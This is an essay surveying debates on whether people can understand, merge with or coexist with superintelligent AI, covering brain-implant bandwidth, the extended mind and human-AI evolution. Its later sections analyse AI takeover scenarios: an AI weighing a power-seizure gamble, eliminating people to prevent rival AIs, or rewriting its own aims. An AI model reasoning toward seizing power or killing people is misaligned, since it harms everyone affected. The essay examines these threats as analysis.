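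Harris worries mainly that superhuman AI might arrive before a working implant does. The implant might be harder to design than the AI, and people might even need the AI's help to design it. Deutsch replies that before AIs can do thousands of years of thinking in minutes, they will be only a year or so ahead of people. He thinks they could help people keep up at that stage, using technology that people can use too. Harris objects that the stage might last only minutes or hours.

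When Harris presses him, Deutsch agrees that he is making two different claims. The first is that people could in principle catch up with any intelligence, which he describes as a claim about "what must be so". The second is that people can make the arrival of AI go well "if we play our cards right". So far, events have come in the order Harris feared. AI is already proving famous theorems, but nobody has an implant that makes them think faster.

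### Explanations that nobody could think of

People's past success at explaining things can't show that they can explain everything. We know only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and we would have the same record of them even if there were others that no human could think of. The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a man who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

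In his book, Deutsch replies that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than the supernatural. If we accept that some things are beyond our understanding, he argues, we had no good reason to give up myths like the ancient Greek one that blamed winter on the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld.

This is a good reason not to abandon a difficult problem, but it doesn't show that every problem has a solution people can understand. Something can be beyond one kind of mind without being supernatural, as radio waves are beyond dogs.

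The idea is also less arbitrary than Deutsch suggests, because AI might make it testable. If specialists kept failing to make sense of an AI's successful theory, Deutsch could say that the theory contained no explanation. That claim would be harder to defend if a second AI, built independently, learned the theory from the first, used it to solve new problems and noticed where it failed. Nobody has yet reported such a case.

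### Limited brains with good tools

People might understand far more than their brains seem to allow, even if they are not universal explainers. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis point out in *The end of science?* (2020) that arguments for cognitive closure usually concern a single brain working without help. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but people know a great deal about it because instruments can detect it. Writing also extends memory, and computers handle climate models that no scientist could work through unaided. People also extend one another's minds. Probably no physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but the physicists involved understand it together.

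Mathematics lets people reason accurately about things they can't picture, such as a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. A square has four corners, which you can label with two coordinates that are each 0 or 1. A cube needs three coordinates, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners, and a tesseract needs four, so it has 16. Four edges meet at each corner of the tesseract and every edge joins two corners, which makes 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Anyone who follows this can work out that the five-dimensional version has 32 corners and 80 edges, and so understands something about a shape they can't picture.

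Intuition can improve with practice too. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, while experts can often tell roughly what the answer should be before they calculate it. Analogies help people develop this intuition, and one analogy can build on another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Rutherford later compared the atom to the planets orbiting the sun.

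If human understanding has limits, Boudry and colleagues expect them to make progress slower and more expensive rather than stop it. They argue that anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond people must show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring a solution any closer. That is almost impossible to show. It would be just as hard to prove that people can understand everything, and Boudry and colleagues don't claim that they can.

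Boudry's *Human intelligence* (The Conversation, 2019) adds an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog cannot even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime number, whereas people can ask questions and keep improving them. It would seem odd if people could understand a question perfectly well but never its answer. Still, McGinn's imaginary creature, which wonders why ice melts but cannot conceive of atoms, suggests this could happen.

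These arguments work well against McGinn's confident claim that people will never understand consciousness. They are less reassuring about AI. If people make slow progress on hard problems while AI moves through them quickly, people could fall further behind every year without ever reaching a limit on what they can understand.

Tools extend human understanding only if the people using them can then explain the result and apply it to new cases. Scientists wrote the equations in a climate model and can explain them. But if an AI invented its own theory and used it to make discoveries, the people and the AI together might be said to understand the theory, even if none of the people did.

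The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a report on a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review. He hopes other tools, quite possibly AI systems, will break those solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has had some success with this in chess, where grandmasters solved puzzles more accurately after studying ideas from the program AlphaZero. But she admits that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, where researchers also have to explain their methods to colleagues.

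### Many kinds of intelligence

Kelly thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether AI will become smarter than people. Intelligence has many dimensions, he says, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on a single scale. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. He also thinks engineers will always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do nothing especially well. Kelly concedes he could be wrong about all this.

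He is right that there may be no single scale, but the idea of a superintelligence makes sense without one, because we can still compare two minds if one is better at everything. If two minds were equally likely to be ahead at each of twenty unrelated abilities, the chance that one would be ahead at all twenty would be about one in 500,000. But abilities are often related. Most adults are better than most five-year-olds at nearly every intellectual task because growing up improves many abilities at once, and training a larger AI model can do the same.

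The results of 2026 count against Kelly's claim that trade-offs would make a do-everything machine mediocre. Large language models are close to being such a machine. 72news.ru reports that one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The same model can also write software and draft a letter. Kelly's narrower prediction, that no single AI will be better than people at everything, has held so far. But he accepts that machines as a group can already outdo people physically, although no single machine can. If AIs as a group outdid people intellectually, it would hardly matter that no single AI could.

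Kelly's view also gives Deutsch little support. Deutsch believes human minds are universal, whereas Kelly describes them as a very specific type, in a corner of the space of possible minds. Kelly's list of minds that people might one day build or meet includes one that uses quantum computing and whose logic people could not understand. If Kelly is right, people might be unable to understand an AI just because it was very different from them in one respect, even if it was no smarter overall.

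Kelly's criticism of "thinkism", his term for the belief that progress requires only more intelligence, is better support for the idea that people can keep up. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider, and cells would still take days or months to respond to an experiment. Deutsch and Pinker agree that the need for experiments would slow down any runaway AI. People might then have time to understand each discovery in biology or physics before the next one arrives. They would have much less time in mathematics, which needs no experiments.

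## The case that people will integrate with AI

If AI makes discoveries faster than people can absorb them, people might keep up by integrating with it. Deutsch's answer to the problem of speed relies on this, since he expects people to use implants to think faster. Other writers think people will integrate with AI through everyday tools, evolution, or the institutions that use it.

### Merging with machines

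The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of a physical merger. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, when people who had merged with AI would be vastly more intelligent than anyone today. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. He expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to remote computers.

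Kurzweil thinks the neocortex recognizes patterns in layers, with higher layers handling more abstract ones. When our ancestors' neocortex grew, they gained language, art and science. He expects artificial layers to bring a similar advance, and he thinks people would experience the extra thinking as their own. On this view, AI couldn't leave people behind because it would be part of them.

*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* dismisses Kurzweil's dates as obsolete, because scientists are still far from understanding the human brain. This is a better objection to his prediction about implants than to his prediction about AI. Engineers built today's AI without understanding the brain, and human-level AI by 2029 no longer looks far-fetched. But an artificial layer of neocortex would have to exchange meaningful signals with living neurons, and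 nobody knows how to build one that can.

Today's brain-computer interfaces do much simpler jobs. Most record neural activity and translate it into commands for a machine, and some also stimulate neurons to produce sensations. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, first put its implant in a person in January 2024, and said two years later that 21 people had joined its trials. The participants have severe paralysis or similar conditions, and the implant lets them control a computer by thinking about moving. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, and expects the work to take decades.

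Both companies also want to connect healthy people with AI. Musk says people have a "bandwidth problem" because they can't communicate fast enough with their fingers. If he is right, a better connection would help people express thoughts they already have.

### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that those faster thoughts don't exist. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, 20 good questions can yield 20 bits, enough to pick out one thing from about a million (2^20). The other player takes a few seconds to think of that thing, which is a rate of 10 bits per second or less.

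They get the same figure for typing. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and an average word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In one memory contest, competitors study a shuffled pack of cards and later recall its order. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, so he took in about 18 bits per second without typing or saying anything. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in about 12 bits per second while inspecting it before putting on the blindfold, then spends about as long turning it. If hands were much slower than minds, he would spend nearly all his time turning.

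Some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The rate also depends on what researchers count. According to *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a comparison of human speech with animal communication, speech carries about 39 bits per second if you count its sounds but about 13 if you count its words. So 10 bits per second is a rough figure, and the true one could be several times higher. That would barely change the comparison with the senses, since the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

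At 10 bits per second, a whole life's experience comes to surprisingly little data. Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has

80 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 1.7 billion seconds

of waking life. That makes 17 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

AI systems take in far more text than a person can. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute for every waking minute of an 80-year life would read about 6.7 billion words, so reading Llama 3's training data would take more than 1,600 lifetimes.

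People can understand a great deal from very little information if they already have the right background. One physicist can write the equations of electromagnetism on a napkin and another will see what they mean. A newcomer might need several years of study first, because people take in information slowly. People could therefore learn a lot from an AI that explained its discoveries briefly, in concepts they already had. They would have much more trouble with a discovery that required years of new background, or with one whose explanation nobody could shorten.

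### Would an implant remove the limit?

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that engineers may never get around this limit.

The brain implants that Zheng and Meister discuss are slower than the fast typist they describe. One turned imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or about 1.5 bits per second. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, half the typist's speed. These speeds are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because both systems date from 2023 or earlier and were made for people who had lost the ability to move or speak.

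In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) gives a more detailed reason to expect diminishing returns. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an implant records, the brain states software can identify from them, and the thoughts a person recognizes and confirms as what they want to say. Extra electrodes can record far more signals without greatly increasing how many thoughts a person can confirm. For example, an implant might detect several words someone is considering, but the person still has to choose one. Jiang expects implants to bring large gains at first, especially for people with disabilities, and much smaller ones once the user's own choices become the slowest step.

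He also suggests that brains evolved to match the speed of bodies. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, but their main rhythms kept similar frequencies, possibly because muscles work in much the same way in all mammals and need to receive commands at about the same pace. A brain that formed intentions a thousand times faster would need timing that no mammal has evolved.

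Jiang concedes that people might still have a faster inner stream of plans or ideas. All the existing measurements come from people doing particular tasks with ordinary bodies, so a faster stream could have gone undetected.

An implant might also put knowledge into the brain. Jiang doubts that it could install a skill such as playing the piano, because copying a pianist's brain activity would not give you her hands, muscle control or habits of correcting mistakes. You would still have to practise, though the implant might help you learn faster. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas directly. That question matters more for understanding AI's discoveries, and research on physical skills can't settle it. A new theory, however, would have to connect with what the person already knew, and no two brains store knowledge in quite the same way.

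Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has a commercial interest, accepts that human thought is slow but still wants high-bandwidth implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he describes a fairground game where you throw a basketball into the left hoop if you see a cat and the right hoop if you see a dog. Each decision takes one bit, but a paralysed player who could only tell a robot "left" or "right" would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. This is a good argument for restoring people's movement and senses, but it gives no reason to expect that an implant would improve people's understanding.

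Kurzweil could make the stronger reply that the measurements show how fast an ordinary brain works, while his artificial layers would do extra thinking as well as carry messages. Meister told Scientific American that human thought wouldn't seem so slow if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once. At 10 bits per second each, that would be 10,000 bits per second. But he calls our inability to have many thoughts at once a deep mystery, so engineers don't yet know what an implant would have to change. The person would also need a way to combine the thoughts.

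If a person were aware only of an artificial layer's results, they might know more without understanding more. Brains already do a lot of work that their owners can't observe, such as recognizing a friend's face. An artificial layer might supply the answer to a physics problem in the same way, as a confident hunch. The person would then be like a chicken-sexer, who can usually tell a chick's sex but can't explain how.

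### Thinking with tools

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers that needed no surgery. He compared it to the relationship between a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work needed for insights and decisions.

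Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think. He once spent hours plotting graphs to compare some experiments, and once he finished, he saw the answer almost at once. If a computer had plotted the graphs, he would still have worked out the answer himself, but hours sooner.

He didn't expect the partnership to last forever, since machines might eventually do better by themselves. He guessed that people would have about 15 years of productive symbiosis first, though he said it might be 10 years or 500. AI systems now do some of the work he reserved for people, such as proposing hypotheses. Experiments can now test whether people still improve on what AI can do alone.

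The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, and he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as she believed it before she recalled it.

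In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as part of that person's mind. They do count the notebook used by Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, because he has it with him constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote down the information himself after accepting it, though they are less sure that this last condition is essential. A chatbot on a phone is also constantly at hand and easy to consult. But it makes mistakes, so people shouldn't trust it automatically, and most of what it could tell them is new to them, so they haven't already accepted it.

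Critics such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that depending on something doesn't make it part of your mind. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto's notebook, it only stores an address, and understanding requires more than storing information. If Otto copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into it, he might have the proof in the same sense that he has the address, but he couldn't explain why it works or use its ideas on another problem.

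Unlike a notebook, an AI can answer questions and apply what it contains. Otto and an AI together might pass every test of understanding a proof. But if the AI did all the explaining, the understanding would still be there without Otto. He would have a better claim to share in it if his questions and judgements changed what the pair could do.

In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark makes the optimistic case that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. He compares present worries about AI with Plato's worry that writing would weaken people's memories. He doesn't think every such system is good, and he wants people to learn when to trust an AI and when to question it. The comparison with writing is only partly reassuring, because an AI, unlike a book, can come up with arguments for someone who has stopped trying to.

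Designers might be able to encourage people to keep trying. In *Self++*, Piumsomboon (2026) warns that users may lose track of the difference between their own intentions and an AI's suggestions. He proposes that AI systems should make their aims and uncertainty visible, always let people override them, and adjust their help as people learn. For example, an electrician in training might see arrows and ghostly hands through a headset while working on a real panel, and see fewer of them as she improved. Being able to override an AI keeps people in control, but gradually reducing its help does more for their understanding, because they eventually have to do the job without it.

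*Instrumental succession* argues that the merger of people and AI has already begun, because language models consist of patterns from human thought and use human concepts to reason. If so, people have a better chance of understanding AI than they would have with an alien mind. But people don't automatically understand something because it came from human thought. They still have to study it, as they would the books in a library.

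### Becoming one evolutionary individual

More than a billion years ago, two kinds of microbe combined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether people and AI might do something similar. They use "evolutionary individual" to mean something that natural selection acts on as a whole.

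People already train AI systems that influence how they behave. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists other early signs of integration, such as AI's effects on whom people meet and what jobs they get. But integration would require more than dependence on AI. Combinations of people and AI would also have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on the features that made some of them more successful.

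In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that people could integrate with AI quite easily. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If society also gave each child an AI copied from the ones their parents used, the child would inherit both parts of the human-AI partnership. Partnerships that made better decisions about health might raise more children, who would receive similar AIs, so the successful combination would become more common.

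Hundreds of millions of people now use the same few AI models, so selection has little variation to act on. Selection would also be slow, because human generations last 25 years or more, while companies release new models every few months. Even if people and AI eventually became one individual, it would probably happen too late to help anyone keep up with the AI of the next few decades.

Companies might change faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey imagines a business that stores its routines, training and ways of making decisions in an AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a business much like the first. Market competition would then favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects these businesses to hire and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines, and understanding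 those routines might not help an employee at all.

The parts of a new individual also tend to lose their independence. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to its nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them, because selection would favour whichever arrangement worked best.

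Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But it was the new individuals that were more complex and stable, which is less comforting if people would be the parts. Mitochondria are hugely successful by number, since nearly every animal and plant cell contains them, but few people would want to live like one. The prospect also resembles gradual disempowerment, although Rainey and Hochberg don't think it is inevitable. They want people to steer the process so that humans cooperate with AI and keep their agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

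Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a combination of people and AI could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a single thinker. People could therefore evolve jointly with AI without sharing in what it understands, just as mitochondria are part of a person but don't share in that person's understanding.

### Institutions that direct AI

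The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in charge without merging with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it resembles a separate species. They expect its effects to be large but slow to arrive. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace, and that people will spend more of their time deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it.

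People can have access to a capable AI without using it. In an interview that O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan said that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Most people hadn't changed their habits to use the better models.

AI has become much more capable since then. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main argument, but they now expect AI to do more of the work. In the abstract for *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Narayanan says that AI might automate most cognitive labour and that people should take this possibility seriously. He still expects the effects to unfold over decades. In July he told Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, that the change might be on the scale of the industrial revolutions.

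In the same interview, quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely and that people will keep the rest, including working out what to do next. He thinks they are very unlikely to leave this to AI because of "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody has thought to guard against.

That is a good reason for people to keep such work, but it doesn't show that they will. A company that let AI decide what to do next might move faster than its competitors and put pressure on them to follow. The work may also be less of a human speciality than Narayanan expects. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an August 2026 essay that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but they based this on two case studies and called the evidence early.

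They have always had critics who expect faster change. Thompson calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, then asks what would happen if it were wrong. If AI began to improve itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion, its abilities might grow too quickly for institutions to adapt. Narayanan told O'Reilly that technology would still spread slowly even with this kind of self-improvement. He was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He said the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improving AI as a possible cause, though he added that he wasn't losing sleep over it.

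Even without a discontinuity, slow adoption protects jobs and institutions better than it protects human understanding. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a treatment that an AI discovered, and doctors could study it in the meantime. But an AI can publish a thousand proofs in a week, and mathematicians fall behind even if nobody uses them.

People can also direct work they don't understand. A hospital manager who can't perform surgery can still run a surgical department, because she can ask other surgeons whether a colleague is doing a bad job. If AI surgeons became so advanced that no human surgeon could judge them, she would have to rely on patients' results or another AI's opinion. She would still be in charge, but she would find out about some mistakes only after they had hurt people.

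### Understanding more, or only benefiting

Suppose an AI discovers a material that carries electricity without resistance at room temperature, and a theory that explains why. Engineers could build better power lines from it even if no one understood the theory. People would have integrated with AI in one sense, because they would have cheaper electricity and depend on AI for what to make next.

People would have integrated with the AI in a more ambitious sense if physicists who worked with it came to understand the theory. A physicist who understood it could predict that another material would work, explain why, and notice if the theory failed in strong magnetic fields. If she could do this only with the AI's help, Clark and Chalmers might say that she and the AI understood the theory together. If she just passed the AI's answers on to the engineers, it would be hard to say that she understood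 anything new.

People who forecast integration don't always say which of these they mean. Kurzweil hopes for the second, while the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe would work fairly well with the first, as long as people could still tell when something had gone wrong. People have often managed with the first. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until John Vane found out in 1971. Until then, doctors could still see whether a patient's fever had gone down.

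## The case that people will be left behind but unharmed

People used aspirin for seventy years before anyone understood how it worked, and some writers expect that we will similarly live alongside a superintelligence without understanding it or merging with it. Depending on its goals, the AI might lose interest in people and turn elsewhere (departure), look after them (guardianship), or keep them around for its own reasons (coexistence).

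### Departure

The best-known accounts of departure are fiction. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XIV, finds strategy trivial compared with philosophy and refuses to work on it. The military hands it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists and then falls silent. Another machine, Honest Annie, won't talk to people at all. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She admits that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Eventually all the operating systems leave together for a place she can't explain to him.

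These stories contain an argument, though they aren't evidence about what AI will do. People want land, status and power over others largely because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. An AI with a different history might not want them. If it cared only about subjects that people can't grasp, it would have little reason to rule us.

An AI with no interest in people could still harm them, as builders laying a car park crush snails. Its departure would be safe only if it wanted nothing that people need, and even thinking takes energy. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so an AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would have good reason to start in our solar system. The operating systems in *Her* avoid this problem by learning to run without matter, which no known physics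 allows.

A departing AI would also leave behind people who know how to build another one. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He says OpenAI would call it a failure and build a replacement. Departure would then protect people only if every later AI left too. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the next superintelligence could become a rival to the first, so the first would have a reason to get rid of people before they built it.

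The researcher Carl Shulman replies in the discussion below Soares's essay that a superintelligence could assign several AI police officers to guard each person, using a negligible share of its resources. But an AI that did this would not really have left people behind, and people would have to hope that the police treated them well.

### Guardianship

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to support people as grown children support their parents. In *Robot* (1999), he describes fully automated companies that do all the work, while people tax the companies and live on the revenue. He expects people to "fade away" eventually, but thinks we can probably arrange "a comfortable retirement" first. Governments in this future could no longer force the machines to pay taxes, so people would have to rely on the machines' affection for them, which they would need to build in beforehand.

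Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in August 2025 that AI developers give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doubts that people can keep control of a superintelligence by outthinking it, and the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby whose mother responds when it cries. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he wants AIs to care more about people than about themselves, and thinks only AIs like that could protect us from rogue ones. He calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

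A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code and delete its maternal instinct. Hinton answered this objection in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. The argument is a good one, because an AI would judge any change to its aims by the aims it already had, so an AI that cared about people would want to go on caring. But by the same reasoning, an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to start.

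Guardianship therefore depends on developers giving AI the right aim before it becomes too powerful to correct. Nobody has a reliable way to do this, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). Mammals acquired maternal instincts because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Companies keep the AI models that customers will pay for, which favors helpful models but may not make them devoted.

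### Coexistence

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help regulate Earth's climate, thought AI would need them. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts electronic beings that think about 10,000 times faster than people and regard us roughly as we regard plants. He expects them to preserve us and other living things anyway, because life keeps the planet cool, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and an overheated Earth would endanger machines as well as animals.

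This route works even if the AI doesn't care about people, as long as it wants a cool Earth and has no better way of getting one. The second condition is doubtful. The Sun brightens by only about 1 percent every hundred million years, and long before that mattered, a superintelligence could probably put a sunshade in space or move its computers off the planet. Lovelock's argument also gives the AI more reason to protect forests and plankton than people, because people have recently been warming the planet.

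*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, offers a reason to keep people that doesn't depend on the climate. An AI that is about to turn planets into computers can expect to learn far more, perhaps including some use for people. It would be wise to keep them until then, because recreating them later might take more resources than preserving them, and the recreated people would be less inclined to trust it. This is a reason to keep some people, or perhaps good records of them, but a weak reason to keep eight billion.

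People could also give AI a reason to coexist by offering it a deal. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that developers should train AIs to be very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

Risk aversion could lead an AI to cooperate even when trying to seize power would gain it more on average. Suppose an AI can have 1 percent of the world's resources for certain if it cooperates. If it tries to seize everything, it has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise gets nothing. The gamble yields 5 percent on average, five times as much as the deal. But suppose the AI values each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that a share x is worth √x to it. The deal is then worth √0.01 = 0.1 and the gamble only 0.05 × √1 = 0.05, so the AI takes the deal. It would prefer the gamble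 if its chance of success rose above 10 percent. Such deals could therefore keep the peace while AI is fairly weak, but they would offer less protection as it got stronger.

People would also need to understand the contracts they signed. One commenter on *The Sun is big* asks how a society could respect dogs' property rights when anyone trading with a dog could cheat it out of everything. An AI could similarly honor every contract it made with people and still end up owning the world.

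### Can people count on a little sunlight?

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development think people will be safe even if AI doesn't care about them, because the solar system is so big. Even an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of the sunlight.

By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so its share of the Sun's output is

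πR² / 4πd² = R²/(4d²).

R is about 6.4 million metres and d about 150 billion metres, which makes the share about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI has no reason to leave Earth its sunlight just because that light is a tiny share of the Sun's output. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily send you $77, but he won't, because he doesn't want to. If an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies use so little energy. Each runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 billion watts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

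Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But that result assumes the alternative to trade is being left alone, and a superintelligence might also be able to take what it wants. It might get more from the sunlight than people could offer in return. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Soares observes that most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

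Some readers thought Arnault was a poor example. According to one commenter on *The Sun is big*, he has given about $100 million to charity, so he does spare a little for others. He couldn't afford to give everyone on Earth $77, which would cost about $600 billion, but an AI would have to spare only one Earth. People would also be asking to keep something they already have, which seems more reasonable than asking for a gift.

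Yudkowsky's narrower point survives these objections. If Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more than two billion things he could buy. Likewise, people can expect an AI to set aside resources for them only if something draws its attention to them. The argument from the size of the solar system fails on its own because that size wouldn't draw an AI's attention to people.

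### Would a little goodwill be enough?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI might spare people. Replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a very slight wish to keep people alive would be enough to save them.

He thinks the Dyson sphere matters less than the by-products of rapid industrial growth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) also urges people who forecast Dyson spheres to think harder about what building one would take. Waste heat would become a problem much sooner. Civilization uses about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If AI-run factories doubled their power use every year, within about 13 years they would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the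 Sun, and the planet would warm by roughly 50°C.

To spare people, an AI would have to pause while it built them shelters, or put its factories in space. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Any delay would shrink the region the AI could reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of range. A spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach anything within about 16 billion light-years, and each year of waiting shortens that radius by about one light-year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, a year's delay would put about two parts in ten billion (3 ÷ 16 billion) of that region out of reach, and a month's delay would put a twelfth of that amount out of reach.

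People spend far more than a trillionth of the world's income, or about $100 a year, on things that hardly concern them. Christiano's examples are protecting wildlife, treating fictional characters well and honouring other cultures' gods. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would care nothing about the civilization that created it. He still thinks an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, in the fighting if not through indifference.

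A small share can still be a large amount. An AI that delayed by a year would lose about four galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper spends all her money on peaches rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise choose the galaxies every time.

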